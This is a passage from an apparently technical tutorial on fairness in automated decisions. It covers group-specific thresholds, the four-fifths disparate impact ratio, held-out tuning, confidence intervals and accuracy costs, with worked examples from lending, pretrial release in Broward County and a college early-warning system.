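A lender may want to limit several gaps at once, for example in selection rates and in precision. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, found that searching for thresholds directly can be unreliable in such cases, because small samples make the estimates noisy. They instead start by plotting, for each group, the pairs of true and false positive rates that the model can reach with any threshold or mixture of thresholds. They then choose the pair for each group that gives the best accuracy within all the limits. Finally, they find the mixture of thresholds that produces those rates while changing as few of the model's original decisions as possible. The method works with any number of groups. On COMPAS and newer census data, it kept the gaps in selection rates, error rates and precision within set limits at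 the same time.

Sakata and Fukuchi use the same threshold search as Zeng and colleagues but change the model that supplies the scores. When a lender relaxes its target, some people return to the decision the model would have given them without a target. The accuracy the lender regains depends on how far those people's scores are from 0.5. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore train the model to move scores in the affected range towards the thresholds for exact equality. The lender can still change its target later without retraining the model.

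They compared this with the ordinary threshold search on Adult, COMPAS and two sets of face photographs. Their measure combined accuracy and equality over ten targets. The new method scored higher on all four data sets, and the clearest gain was from 0.73 to 0.82 on one of the photograph sets. On Adult, the score rose only from 0.785 to 0.801, which is less than the variation between runs. A lender with tabular data like Adult therefore has little reason so far to replace the simpler search.

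## Tuning on one set of people and testing on another

A lender that sets its thresholds using this year's applicants may not get the same ratio among next year's. Many models score the people in their training data differently from everyone else. Even when a model doesn't, one sample of applicants differs from the next by chance.

### Why training scores mislead

A flexible model, such as a deep decision tree or gradient boosting with many rounds, partly memorises its training data. It gives scores close to 1 to the people in that data who repaid and close to 0 to those who defaulted. New applicants with similar records get less extreme scores.

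Suppose the training data contain 1,000 people from each group, and the model scores 400 advantaged and 200 disadvantaged people above 0.5. To reach a ratio of 0.8, the lender must approve another 120 disadvantaged people. Nearly all of the remaining 800 people in that group defaulted, so their training scores are close to 0. The 320th-highest score in the group is 0.08, so the lender sets t0 there.

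Now another 1,000 people from each group apply, and their scores are more spread out. The model scores 380 advantaged applicants above 0.5. It scores 170 disadvantaged applicants above 0.5 and another 290 between 0.08 and 0.5. The lender therefore approves 46% of the disadvantaged group and 38% of the advantaged one, a ratio of 1.21. With different invented scores, the ratio could instead fall below 0.8.

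A decision tree with no depth limit is an extreme case. It keeps splitting the training data until everyone at an end point has the same outcome, so almost every training score is exactly 0 or 1. The lender could then approve 200 disadvantaged people or all 1,000, but could not approve 320 at any threshold.

### Three sets of people

The safer procedure uses different people for each step:

1. Train the model on one set.
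2. Score a second set with the finished model, recalibrate if necessary, and choose the thresholds.
3. Apply the model and thresholds to a third set, and report the ratio, error rates and precision found there.

A separate test set is necessary because tuning fits the thresholds to chance patterns in the tuning set as well as real ones. If the developers dislike the test result and adjust the thresholds, they need new people for the next test.

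Jiang and Dobriban used 30% of their data for training and 35% each for tuning and testing, and repeated their experiments with 50 random splits. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used half of their 168,550 student records for training and a quarter each for tuning and testing. They added artificial cases to balance the training set but left the other two sets unchanged. That matters because selection rates in a rebalanced tuning set would differ from those among real applicants.

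When data are scarce, cross-validation makes better use of them. For example, the developers can split the data into five parts and train five models, each on four of the parts, so that everyone gets a score from the model that did not train on them. They choose the thresholds using these scores and then train the final model on everyone. To test the result, they have to repeat the whole procedure several times, each time holding out some people for the test. However, the final model differs slightly from the five that produced the scores, so its scores may run slightly higher or lower.

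In the Adult experiment, Besse and colleagues tuned the women's threshold on the training data, not on a separate tuning set. The ratio was about 0.8 on the test data, so the threshold also worked on new people. But this was an easy case, because each training set had about 44,000 people, the logistic regression had few weights to fit, and the decision tree had at most 32 end points, too few to memorise individuals. The result is weak evidence for a model trained on a few hundred cases. It is also weak evidence for applicants from another year or place, since the training and test data came from the same survey.

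### How well fairness targets carry over

*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) examined methods that build a fairness requirement into the training of a neural network. On the COMPAS data, with gender as the sensitive attribute, fairness differed noticeably between the training and test data for every method. The difference was largest when there was little training data, and it varied between methods. These methods adjust a whole network, so they can fit chance patterns in the data far more easily than a method that sets only one threshold per group.

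*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) describes when the gap in selection rates measured on the training data reliably reflects the gap in the population. The model must not depend too closely on the training sample, and neither group's share of the population may be close to zero. Tuning on held-out data mostly removes the dependence, because the model is already fixed, but it doesn't solve the problem of a very small group.

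Using held-out tuning, Jiang and Dobriban set a limit of 5 percentage points on the gap in selection rates. On COMPAS, the gap in the test data averaged 5 points, with a standard deviation of 3 points across the 50 splits. On the much larger census data, it also averaged 5 points, with a standard deviation of 1. An average equal to the limit implies that many single splits exceeded it, and the paper counts a limit as met if the result is within two standard deviations of it. When the same limit applied to the gap in precision, the average gap was 7 points on both data sets. A method from 2019 also averaged a 5-point gap in selection rates on COMPAS, but its standard deviation was 17 points, so a single use could have produced a gap far from the average.

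Tuning thresholds on held-out data can also fail when a group has few people in that data. *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction* (2022) chose a separate threshold for each group of patients in models that predict death in hospital, aiming to improve predictions rather than equalise selection rates. The separate thresholds made little difference for large groups, such as middle-aged patients, but worsened predictions on the test data for small groups, such as patients under 30, probably because the best threshold for a few validation patients was not the best one for the test patients.

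### A confidence interval for the ratio

Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, calculated how much the disparate impact ratio varies from sample to sample. The ratio depends on four averages: the share of all applicants who belong to each group, and the share of all applicants who both belong to that group and get a yes. In a large sample, the errors in these averages roughly follow a bell curve. The *delta method* treats the ratio as a straight-line function of the averages over the small range in which they are likely to vary. The ratio's error then also roughly follows a bell curve, whose width depends on how much each average varies and how the averages vary together.

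Besse and colleagues later used the Adult data to check the formula against the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing data. The formula gave an interval from 0.349 to 0.384, and 1,000 bootstrap samples gave 0.349 to 0.385.

Their formula contains a four-by-four table of variances and covariances, but it simplifies. With n0 and n1 people in the two groups, calculate

s = √[(1 − r0)/(n0 × r0) + (1 − r1)/(n1 × r1)]

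The delta-method interval is then

ratio × (1 ± 1.96s)

A common alternative applies the same reasoning to the logarithm of the ratio. Its interval runs

from ratio / e^(1.96s) to ratio × e^(1.96s)

The two intervals nearly agree in large samples, but the log version is safer in small ones because its lower end can't fall below zero and it allows for the ratio's longer upper tail.

If the selection rates are 32% and 40%, with 1,000 people in each group, then s = √(0.68/320 + 0.60/400) ≈ 0.060, and e^(1.96s) is about 1.125. The ratio is 0.80, and its interval runs from 0.71 to 0.90. With 100 people in each group, the interval runs from 0.55 to 1.16, so we could not tell from the data which group has the higher rate.

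Raghavan and Kim illustrate the problem with two firms that both hire 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67. One firm had 100 applicants of each sex, and the other had 10 of each. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would have shown adverse impact against men. The log formula gives an interval from 0.14 to 3.17 for the smaller firm. The interval for the larger firm is 0.41 to 1.09, so even there a true ratio of 1 remains possible.

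The 2018 paper also applies its formula to a well-known set of German credit decisions. The ratio by applicants' origin was 0.77, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.87. Besse and colleagues conclude that the data cannot show discrimination by the bank, because the ratio is not significantly below 0.8. This reading is generous, since the whole interval is below 1, so the approval rates very probably differ, and a true ratio of 0.70 fits the data as well as one of 0.85. The bank would fail the formal test in the same paper, which treats the ratio as at or below the limit unless the data show otherwise.

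The burden of proof also affects how large a test set a firm chooses. Raghavan and Kim warn that if a firm fails an audit only when the difference is statistically significant, it may choose a small test set, where significance is harder to reach. A firm that has to show a ratio above 0.8 has an incentive to choose a large one.

### Leaving a margin

If the true ratio is exactly 0.8, about half of new samples will have a lower ratio. In the Adult experiment, each test set had about 1,600 women and 3,300 men. If the model approved 27% of the men and the true ratio were 0.8, most test ratios would fall between about 0.72 and 0.89 by chance alone.

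When thresholds are tuned to a ratio of 0.8, sampling error in the tuning set adds to the sampling error in the test set. With 1,000 people per group for tuning and another 1,000 for testing, the test ratio would usually fall between about 0.68 and 0.95.

An institution that wants to be 95% confident of a true ratio above 0.8 therefore has to aim higher. Only the lower end of the interval matters for this purpose, so 1.645 replaces 1.96, and ratio / e^(1.645s) must be at least 0.8. With an advantaged group's selection rate of 40%, the requirements are:

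| People tested in each group | 95% interval around an observed 0.80 | Observed ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55 to 1.16 | 1.06 |
| 400 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 to 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 0.77 to 0.83 | 0.83 |

With 100 people per group, the lender would have to approve the disadvantaged group at a higher rate than the advantaged one to show that the ratio of their approval rates is above 0.8. The lender would do better to collect more data first.

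The margin increases the expected number of errors. In the worked example with 1,000 applicants per group, raising the ratio from 0.80 to 0.88 means approving 352 disadvantaged applicants instead of 320. The 32 extra loans go to people with a 35% chance of repaying, which adds about 10 expected errors to the 12 from the move to 0.80.

All these formulas assume that the people in the sample are independent of one another, so somebody who applies five times should not count as five people.

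### After the system goes live

A well-tested threshold works only for applicants like those in the test. Raghavan and Kim note that a model that passes in New York today may fail there in a few years, so a firm has to test it again for each place and period. Matching the test data to the new pool's racial or gender mix is not enough if applicants' education or work history has changed. Reweighting old data can correct only for differences the firm knows about.

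The ratio can fall even when nobody is worse off. Suppose the lender in the example advertises in a poorer district and attracts 250 additional applicants from the disadvantaged group, all with scores below t0. It still approves 320 people from that group, but now out of 1,250. The selection rate drops from 32% to 25.6%, and the ratio from 0.80 to 0.64. Lowering t0 again would restore the ratio, but the lender should first find out why the ratio fell.

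**Wrong group labels** can widen the real gap in selection rates while making the measured gap smaller. Suppose that the lender has set its thresholds correctly at 0.45 and 0.5, but its records assign a random tenth of each group to the other group. Mislabeled disadvantaged people then face the higher threshold, and mislabeled advantaged people face the lower one. The true selection rates become 30.8% and 42%, a ratio of 0.73. But the lender, using its own records, calculates rates of 34.8% and 38%, a ratio of 0.92.

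The lender also has to decide which threshold applies to someone who doesn't state their group. It should settle this in advance and report results for those people separately. Sometimes too many group labels are missing for any analysis. McConvey and colleagues left first-generation status out of their fairness tests because the college they studied knew whether students were the first in their family to attend college for only 47% of them.

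Staff can also undo the adjustment. Raghavan and Kim point out that when an evaluator treats a score as one factor among many, a ratio calculated from a threshold does not reflect the actual decisions. If loan officers in the example refused a quarter of the 120 applicants who scored 0.45, perhaps because they were used to a threshold of 0.5, the ratio would fall from 0.80 to 0.725. The lender would see this only if it recorded both the system's decision and the final one.

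A monitoring plan has to allow for chance. With 100 applicants per group each month and a true ratio of 0.8, the measured ratio would fall below 0.8 in about half of the months. A lender that retuned its thresholds after every low month would be reacting to random variation. It can instead pool several months and investigate when the whole confidence interval lies below the target, or sooner if the mix of scores or the number of overrides changes sharply. It should also track repayment among approved applicants in each group, since precision can fall while the ratio stays steady.

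### A student early-warning system

Colleges buy early-warning systems to find students who may drop out, so that advisers can contact them. The supplier usually controls the model, so the college can adjust only how it uses the scores. McConvey and colleagues tested how much a public college in Ontario could achieve with that limited control.

McConvey and colleagues could not experiment on the supplier's system, so they built a replica from the college's own records, using gradient boosting. They trained separate models for domestic and international students, recalibrated the scores, and then made no further changes to the models. The replica predicts at enrolment whether a student will complete the programme in the time allowed. Students with scores below about 0.5 go on an adviser's list. McConvey and colleagues don't expect their exact figures to hold for the real system. The predicted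 outcome is also crude, since it counts a student who transfers to another college as unsuccessful.

In this system, a yes is a prediction that the student will succeed, and getting one is not clearly a benefit. A student who gets a yes but does not succeed never hears from an adviser, while a student who gets a no but succeeds takes up an adviser's time and may feel singled out.

Before any adjustment, the replica predicted success for 75.6% of domestic and 91.6% of international students. The ratio is 0.83, which passes the 0.8 test. But 24.4% of domestic students were on the advisers' list, nearly three times the 8.4% of international students.

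McConvey and colleagues then tried six adjustments on 42,138 test students. For residency, training a small separate model on each group's scores changed no predictions, and a method that reverses predictions with a high "bias score" changed only 76. The other four had more effect:

| Adjustment | Domestic, predicted to succeed | International, predicted to succeed | Ratio | Unsuccessful domestic students missed | Unsuccessful international students missed |
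|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 91.6% | 0.83 | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| One lower threshold for everyone | 79.4% | 91.6% | 0.87 | 49.9% | 56.4% |
| Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, favouring international students | 71.3% | 92.1% | 0.77 | 38.4% | 58.2% |
| The same, favouring domestic students | 79.4% | 88.1% | 0.90 | 49.9% | 46.2% |
| Corrections from a substitute model | 75.6% | 95.6% | 0.79 | 43.8% | 77.3% |
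| A 50% target for each group | 47.0% | 43.6% | 1.08 | 16.4% | 8.7% |

The method with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 applies the lower one to the group treated as disadvantaged. McConvey and colleagues' code assigned it to the smallest group, international students, even though that group already had the higher rate of predicted success. The adjustment therefore widened the gap and pushed the ratio below 0.8. When the researchers reran it with the lower threshold for domestic students, the ratio rose to 0.90, but the system missed more unsuccessful domestic students.

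The substitute model made the same mistake. All 706 of its changes favoured international students, and it missed 77.3% of the international students who were unsuccessful, up from 56.3%. It made no changes when it was rerun to favour domestic students. McConvey and colleagues add that a lower rate of predicted success doesn't prove that a group is disadvantaged either, so somebody who knows the students has to make that judgement.

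The 50% target is the most direct use of group-specific thresholds, but it was unworkable. It would put more than half of all students on the list, or about 100 per adviser at a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students. It also cut the share of successful international students the system correctly identified from 98.1% to 50.0%. Much of this damage came from choosing 50% as the target. Before the adjustment, the replica predicted success for about 82% of all students, so a target of 82% for each group would have equalised the rates without making the list longer.

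The international rate also missed its target by more than six points, far more than chance would explain among 17,738 students. Tied scores are a likely cause, because the recalibration method produces many of them and the rule selected only students who scored above the threshold.

The study's title refers to adjustments that improve the figures on a dashboard while the errors students experience stay the same or get worse. Its clearest example is the bias-score method applied to gender, which narrowed the gap between women's and men's true positive rates from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3. But it also raised the share of unsuccessful students whom the system missed from 56.1% to 83.7% for women and from 40.6% to 73.4% for men, which means advisers' lists would have included far fewer of the students who needed help.

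The test set had only 42 students with a non-binary or unrecorded gender, too few for reliable conclusions. The 95% interval for their rate of predicted success ran from 31% to 60%.

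## What the change costs in accuracy, and who bears it

After testing its thresholds on new people, a lender can count the errors the thresholds add. The number depends partly on the gap in base rates, because if the gap is large enough, even a perfect model would have to make mistakes to reach a ratio of 0.8. It also depends on how well the lender's model separates good applicants from bad ones, and on how many people score near the threshold.

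### Errors that no model can avoid

A model that predicted every income in the Adult data correctly would classify about 30% of men and 11% of women as high earners, a ratio of 0.36. To raise the ratio to 0.8 without changing any man's result, it would have to classify 24% of women as high earners. It already identifies every high-earning woman, so each additional positive classification would be a mistake. These mistakes would affect about 13% of women, and women are a third of the sample, so overall accuracy would fall by about 4.4 points (using unrounded base rates).

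Refusing men instead would cost more. Their rate would have to fall to about 14%, which means roughly 5,500 mistakes, compared with 2,200 for approving extra women. So no model of any kind can reach 0.8 on these data with an error rate below 4.4%. With b0 and b1 for the base rates, p0 for the disadvantaged group's share of the applicants and τ for the target ratio, the minimum is

lowest possible error rate = p0 × (τ × b1 − b0)

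If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. With a target of 0.8, the formula applies as long as the disadvantaged group is no more than 1.25 times the size of the advantaged group. Beyond that, refusing people from the advantaged group loses less accuracy than accepting more people from the disadvantaged group. For equal selection rates on Adult, the minimum rises to about 6.5%. Both figures rest on the assumption that the recorded incomes are a fair standard.

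*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* objects to equal selection rates partly because they rule out the perfect predictor. Equal true positive rates allow it, since a perfect model approves every creditworthy applicant in both groups. The accuracy lost by requiring equal true positive rates can therefore shrink to zero as predictions improve.

### How the model changes the cost

The 4.4% is a minimum for the total error rate, so it doesn't come on top of the errors a lender's model already makes. Garivier's logistic regression lost only 2.1 points of accuracy in reaching a ratio of 0.863, while a perfect model would have lost about five.

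The worse model loses less accuracy because some of the extra women it approves are high earners. With the perfect model, every extra woman approved is a low earner, so each approval adds one full error. But if an ordinary model gives someone a 45% chance of a high income, approving her adds only 0.1 expected errors, because refusing her was nearly as likely to be wrong. A small loss of accuracy can therefore mean that the model was not very good at distinguishing high earners from low earners in the first place.

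Sakata and Fukuchi prove a general version of this for scores that are true probabilities. If s is a person's score and the thresholds move away from 0.5, then

accuracy lost = share of people whose decision changes × their average value of |2s − 1|

The last term is 0 for a score of 0.5 and 1 for a score of 0 or 1. Garivier's figures fit this pattern. Women who scored between 0.4 and 0.5 added about 0.06 net errors each, and those who scored between 0.15 and 0.4 added about 0.43 each. If more women had scored just under 0.5, the threshold would not have had to fall so far, and the change would have added far fewer net errors.

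*The cost of fairness in binary classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2018) relates the best accuracy available at a given level of fairness to how closely two probabilities are aligned. One is the probability that a person has a positive outcome, and the other is the probability that the person belongs to the sensitive group, both calculated from the same inputs. If the inputs that predict repayment also predict group membership, closing the gap in selection rates means acting against useful information. If they have little to do with group membership, the selection rates are already similar and there is less to correct. The Adult data are an unfavourable case, since marital status, the strongest predictor of income in Garivier's regression, also differs between the women and the men.

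Equalising selection rates can reduce accuracy even when the groups have equal base rates. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) simulated two populations with the same average risk, one of which had more people at the high end of the scale. A single high threshold selected more people from that population, so equalising the rates would reduce accuracy. Better information could remove this loss, because a perfect model would select the same share of each population.

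### Why overall accuracy hides the change

Overall accuracy is an average over all applicants, including those whose threshold didn't change. If the disadvantaged group makes up 5% of applicants and its error rate doubles from 10% to 20%, overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point.

Accuracy also offsets one kind of error against the other. In Garivier's test, lowering the women's threshold from 0.5 to 0.15 had these effects:

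| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | −2.1 points |
| Accuracy among women | −6.4 points |
| Low-earning women approved | +335 |
| High-earning women refused | −150 |

Only 31% of the extra approvals were right, which nobody could guess from a loss of 2.1 points.

The problem gets worse when positive outcomes are rare, because most correct decisions are then easy refusals. Suppose 200 of 10,000 applicants are truly positive, and a model approves 100 people, 60 of them correctly. A lower threshold for one group adds 100 approvals, 20 of them correct. Accuracy falls by only 0.6 points, but precision falls from 60% to 40%.

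A constructed example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows the same thing for a model that labels people high-risk, where a positive prediction is bad for the person. Lowering one group's threshold from 0.50 to 0.30 raises its false positive rate from 9.3% to 26.9%, level with the other group's. Overall accuracy falls from 75.1% to 72.9%, but precision in the group whose threshold moved falls from 68.5% to 53.9%.

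Accuracy can also exaggerate the damage. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) tracked the lowest accuracy among groups defined by combinations of traits. Threshold adjustment lowered that figure by 13.3 points on average, but balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, fell by only 3.2 points for the worst-off group. For example, suppose 90% of a group's members are negative. Lowering the threshold so that the true and false positive rates both rise by ten points lowers accuracy by eight points but leaves balanced accuracy unchanged. The study concludes that much of the drop was not a real loss to the group. That is a fair conclusion about the model's ability to rank people, but a bank that pays for every false positive would still pay for the additional ones.

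An institution should therefore report the following for each group, before and after the change:

- the number and rate of false positives, and the same for false negatives
- precision
- its own gain or loss, in money or whatever else it is trying to achieve

The last item needs a value for each kind of error. If the decisions in Garivier's test had been loans, the bank would have made 150 more good loans and 335 more bad ones. If each good loan earned one unit, the bank would have lost 185 units overall if each bad loan lost one unit, and 855 if each lost three. Accuracy would have fallen by the same amount in both cases. A lender with real loans can calculate the annual return on each group's loans from their prices and repayments, as Coots and colleagues did in their audit.

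### Lender profits under five rules

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* made an early estimate of the cost in money. It used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850, for Asian, white, Hispanic and Black people. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. The study then calculated the most profitable thresholds under five rules:

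| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal true positive rates | 92.8% |
| Equal true and false positive rates | 80.2% |
| Equal selection rates | 69.8% |

Under a single threshold, Black people who would not default had a much harder time getting a loan than other people who would not default, but they had an easier time when selection rates were equal across groups.

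Profit falls so steeply because the study assumes that a bad loan loses far more than a good loan earns. The lender breaks even on a borrower with an 82% chance of not defaulting, so if a good loan earns 18 units, a bad one loses 82. A loan to someone with a 95% chance then earns 13 units on average, and a loan to someone with a 70% chance loses 12, so making one of each yields almost no profit. Correct refusals also count toward accuracy but earn the lender nothing.

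These figures are not based on any lender's accounts. At a score of 620, a common cut-off for the best interest rates, about 18% of people defaulted on some account, but only about 2% would default on a particular new loan. The study used the higher figure because it made the differences between the rules easier to see. It also required fully equal selection rates, and a ratio of 0.8 would cost the lender less. The 30% loss is better read as evidence that the choice of rule matters to a lender than as a forecast for any real lender.

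### Pretrial release in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how much the change would increase crime. They used 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, from ProPublica's COMPAS data. Since COMPAS scores run only from 1 to 10 and nobody had fitted them to the county, the researchers trained their own logistic regression to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years, using every variable except race.

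Every rule they compared detained 30% of defendants. They set the thresholds on 70% of the data, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. With a single threshold, the rule detained 40% of Black and 18% of white defendants. Among those who were not later arrested for a violent crime, it detained 32% and 14%. They then required various kinds of equality:

| Requirement | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated increase in violent crime |
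|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The increase is in crimes by released defendants, as measured by arrests, which are an imperfect record of crime. If the police arrest one group more readily than others, part of the measured increase isn't real.

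These rules also require more than the four-fifths rule would. Release is the favorable outcome here, and a court using a single threshold would release 60% of Black and 82% of white defendants, a ratio of 0.73. To reach 0.8 while detaining the same number of people, it would have to release about 63% of Black and 79% of white defendants. By that calculation, only about 5% of detainees would be people who would be released under a single threshold, and violent crime would probably increase by less than 3%.

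### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Jiang and Dobriban tested several methods on COMPAS and on newer census data with five groups. One method, which aimed only for similar selection rates, cut the largest gap in those rates from 28 points to 6 on COMPAS and from 25 to 6 on the census data. Accuracy fell by about one point on each dataset, from 68% to 67% and from 79% to 78%. But the gap in precision widened from 7 points to 15 on COMPAS and from 23 to 35 on the census data.

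When Jiang and Dobriban limited the gaps in selection rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and precision all at once, accuracy fell by seven to ten points, to 61% on COMPAS and 69% on the census data. They calculated that the best possible result, even with the test outcomes known in advance, was almost the same, so the loss came from the combination of limits and not from a poor search. Other targets can have very little effect on accuracy. When Benger and Ligett used their lottery to aim for predictive parity between men and women in Californian census data, accuracy fell only from 81.90% to 81.67%.

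*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports much larger losses. Equalising selection rates lowered accuracy by 3.5 points or less on COMPAS and the newer census data, 7.1 to 13.3 points on a medical survey, and 1.0 to 15.9 points on law school data. The high figures are hard to interpret because they include the effect of the software's switch to balanced accuracy. The law school models predict who passes the bar exam, and one was 91% accurate before the adjustment. Most people pass, so a tool that gives failures as much total weight as passes will get many more predictions wrong, even if it doesn't have to equalise selection rates.

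*Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) found that larger corrections reduced accuracy more. It adjusted the scores of 4,000 simulated people in two groups with base rates of roughly 50% and 86%. Narrowing the gap between the groups' scores by about a third lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. Aiming for no gap lowered it by 6.5 points, and some of the gap remained in the test data. This was a single simulated sample, but the growing loss of accuracy agrees with Zeng and colleagues' proof.

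*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2021 study of criminal justice, education and housing programmes by Rodolfa and colleagues, which found that adjusting decisions after training usually reduced accuracy only slightly. It also cites a 2018 result by Corbett-Davies and Goel that the loss is small when knowing someone's group adds little to what can be predicted from the other inputs. Broward County seems to conflict with that rule, at least for equal selection rates. Adding race to the model there didn't improve its predictions, but equal detention rates still meant an estimated 9% more violent crime.

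The newer accuracy figures may describe costs similar in size to a 30% loss of profit or a 9% rise in crime, even though the numbers are much smaller. Suppose that a tenth of the defendants released in Broward County went on to commit a violent crime. Of every 100 defendants, the court releases 70, and seven of them offend. A 9% increase adds 0.63 crimes. Because the number of detainees is fixed, each additional offender released also means one more harmless person detained, which makes about 1.3 extra errors per 100 defendants. That is close to the one-point loss on COMPAS in 2025. These studies provide no evidence that the cost of similar selection rates has changed much since 2017. Better models won't necessarily reduce it, because the minimum comes from the base rates.

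### Who bears each error

When a bank refuses someone who would have repaid, the applicant loses the loan and the bank loses the interest. When it approves someone who defaults, the bank loses money and the borrower is left with a debt and a worse credit record, which may do lasting harm. Lowering t0 reduces the first kind of error and increases the second. It therefore shifts some of the losses from creditworthy applicants to the bank and to the additional borrowers who default, most of whom belong to the group the bank meant to help.

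The bank's accounts show every default under the lower threshold but have no record of the good customers the bank turned away under the old one. A manager who looks only at losses will therefore overestimate the cost of the change.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* argues that the bank should bear the losses from poor predictions. A bank that only maximises profit may gain too little from learning how to assess a small group, so creditworthy members of that group go without loans. If it has to equalise true positive rates, it must approve more people from any group it assesses badly, including more who default. The bank can then reduce its losses by collecting better data, which applicants can't do for themselves. If it has to equalise false positive rates as well, it must treat every group as if it were as hard to assess as the hardest one, and creditworthy people of every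 race find it slightly harder to get a loan.

The argument is weaker when the target concerns only selection rates. A bank can meet such a target by choosing borrowers well in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. This can easily happen when it has little data on one group. A bank that keeps its loans still loses money on defaults, so it has some reason to choose carefully.

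When the number of places is fixed, applicants from the advantaged group bear much more of the cost. In Broward County, equalizing detention rates while jailing the same number of people would mean detaining 30% of each group, up from 18% for white defendants. Low-risk people would make up 17% of those detained, and all of them would be white defendants whom a single threshold would have released. An equal number of Black defendants with higher estimated risks would go free, and the victims of the additional crimes would bear the rest of the cost.

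## Moving thresholds compared with retraining the model

Group-specific thresholds change decisions after the model has scored everyone. An institution can instead retrain the model, either on altered data or with similar selection rates as a training goal. It may have to retrain if it doesn't know applicants' groups when it decides, or if the law forbids it to use them. The evidence mostly favours thresholds when the groups are known and the scores are good.

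### Changing the data or the training

**Reweighting** gives some past cases more influence on the model than others. The usual method compares the number of cases with each combination of group and outcome to the number there would be if group and outcome were unrelated. Among the 300 loan applicants in the first example, 160 would repay, or 53.3%. At that rate, 53.3 of the 100 disadvantaged applicants would repay, but only 40 do. Each of the 40 therefore gets a weight of 53.3 / 40 = 1.33. The other weights follow in the same way:

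| | S=0 | S=1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| Would default | 0.78 | 1.17 |

Resampling has a similar effect.

With these weights, the training data have a disparate impact ratio of exactly 1, but the model's decisions may not. Reweighting doesn't change anybody's income, so if high earners repay more often and the advantaged group has more of them, the model will still favour that group. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) compared four ways of altering the data on three data sets. Reweighting brought the ratio in the data to 1 every time without changing the overall share of positive outcomes. Another method, which re-encodes each person's record to hide the group, also did well on the fairness measures but distorted the data so much that they might be useless for training.

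**A constraint during training** limits the gap in selection rates, or adds a penalty that grows with the gap. This is difficult because a selection rate changes only when somebody crosses the threshold, so a small adjustment to the model often has no effect on the rate and gives the training procedure no indication of how to reduce the gap. Developers therefore limit a measure that changes smoothly, such as the correlation between score and group, and hope that this also narrows the gap in selection rates. Another approach trains a second model to guess people's groups from the first model's predictions, and penalises the first model whenever the guess is right. Zeng and colleagues warn that this kind of training can be unstable.

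Zeng and colleagues also show that these methods are closely related. A threshold of 0.45 is the best choice for a lender that considers refusing a good borrower 0.55 / 0.45, or 1.22, times as bad as approving a bad one. The lender could instead train the model with that weighting for the disadvantaged group and keep the threshold at 0.5, or resample the data until an ordinary model made the same decisions. In theory all three methods give the same result, but the last two require a new model.

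Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, timed several methods on large census data sets. Calculating group thresholds from existing scores usually took a few seconds. Altering the data made training somewhat slower. One constrained method added little time, while two others took 10 to 100 times as long as ordinary training.

| | Group thresholds | Reweighting or resampling | Constraint during training |
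|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Scores | Training data | Training data and procedure |
| Group needed at decision time | Yes | Only if the model uses it as an input | Only if the model uses it as an input |
| Control over the ratio | Direct | Usually indirect | Approximate |
| Extra computing | Seconds | Moderate | From slight to 100 times normal training |
| If the target changes | Recalculate thresholds | Alter the data and retrain | Usually retrain |

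The first row may determine the choice for an institution that buys its model from a supplier. The last row matters when a regulator or a new manager changes the target. One newer kind of model takes the target as an input, so it needs training only once. However, Sakata and Fukuchi note that the network may have to be about twice as wide to match models trained for a single target.

### How a group-blind model equalises rates

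Many constrained models use group membership during training but not when they make decisions. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley argue that such a model can still treat the groups differently by using proxies for group membership.

If the other inputs reveal everyone's group exactly, a flexible model with no group column can still infer the group and apply any pair of thresholds. If the inputs reveal the group only partly, the model has to favour people who resemble the disadvantaged group. Some of these people belong to the other group, and some members of the disadvantaged group don't look typical enough to benefit.

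Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants. Past hiring depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. Women also tended to have longer hair. An ordinary model, which applied a cut-off in years of experience, was 96% accurate and had a disparate impact ratio of 0.26. A group-blind model trained to equalise hiring rates reached a ratio of 1.05 by letting long hair make up for missing experience, but its accuracy fell to 74%. It rejected several women whom the ordinary model would have hired, all with at least 12 years of experience, because their hair was short. It also hired several long-haired men with less experience whom the ordinary model would have rejected.

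Employers are unlikely to record hair length, so the study also used real applications to a computer science master's programme at a large American university. The data covered about 9,000 applicants over 11 years, and the university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates. Lipton and colleagues simulated discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. The remaining inputs, such as country of origin and research interests, predicted gender only slightly better than chance.

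An ordinary model trained on the altered data had a ratio of 0.714. The blind, constrained model raised it to 0.776, the highest it could reach, but rejected 43 people whom the ordinary model would have admitted, including five women. Group-specific thresholds reached 0.783 with the same accuracy. They could also reach a ratio of about 1 with less than one percentage point of additional accuracy loss.

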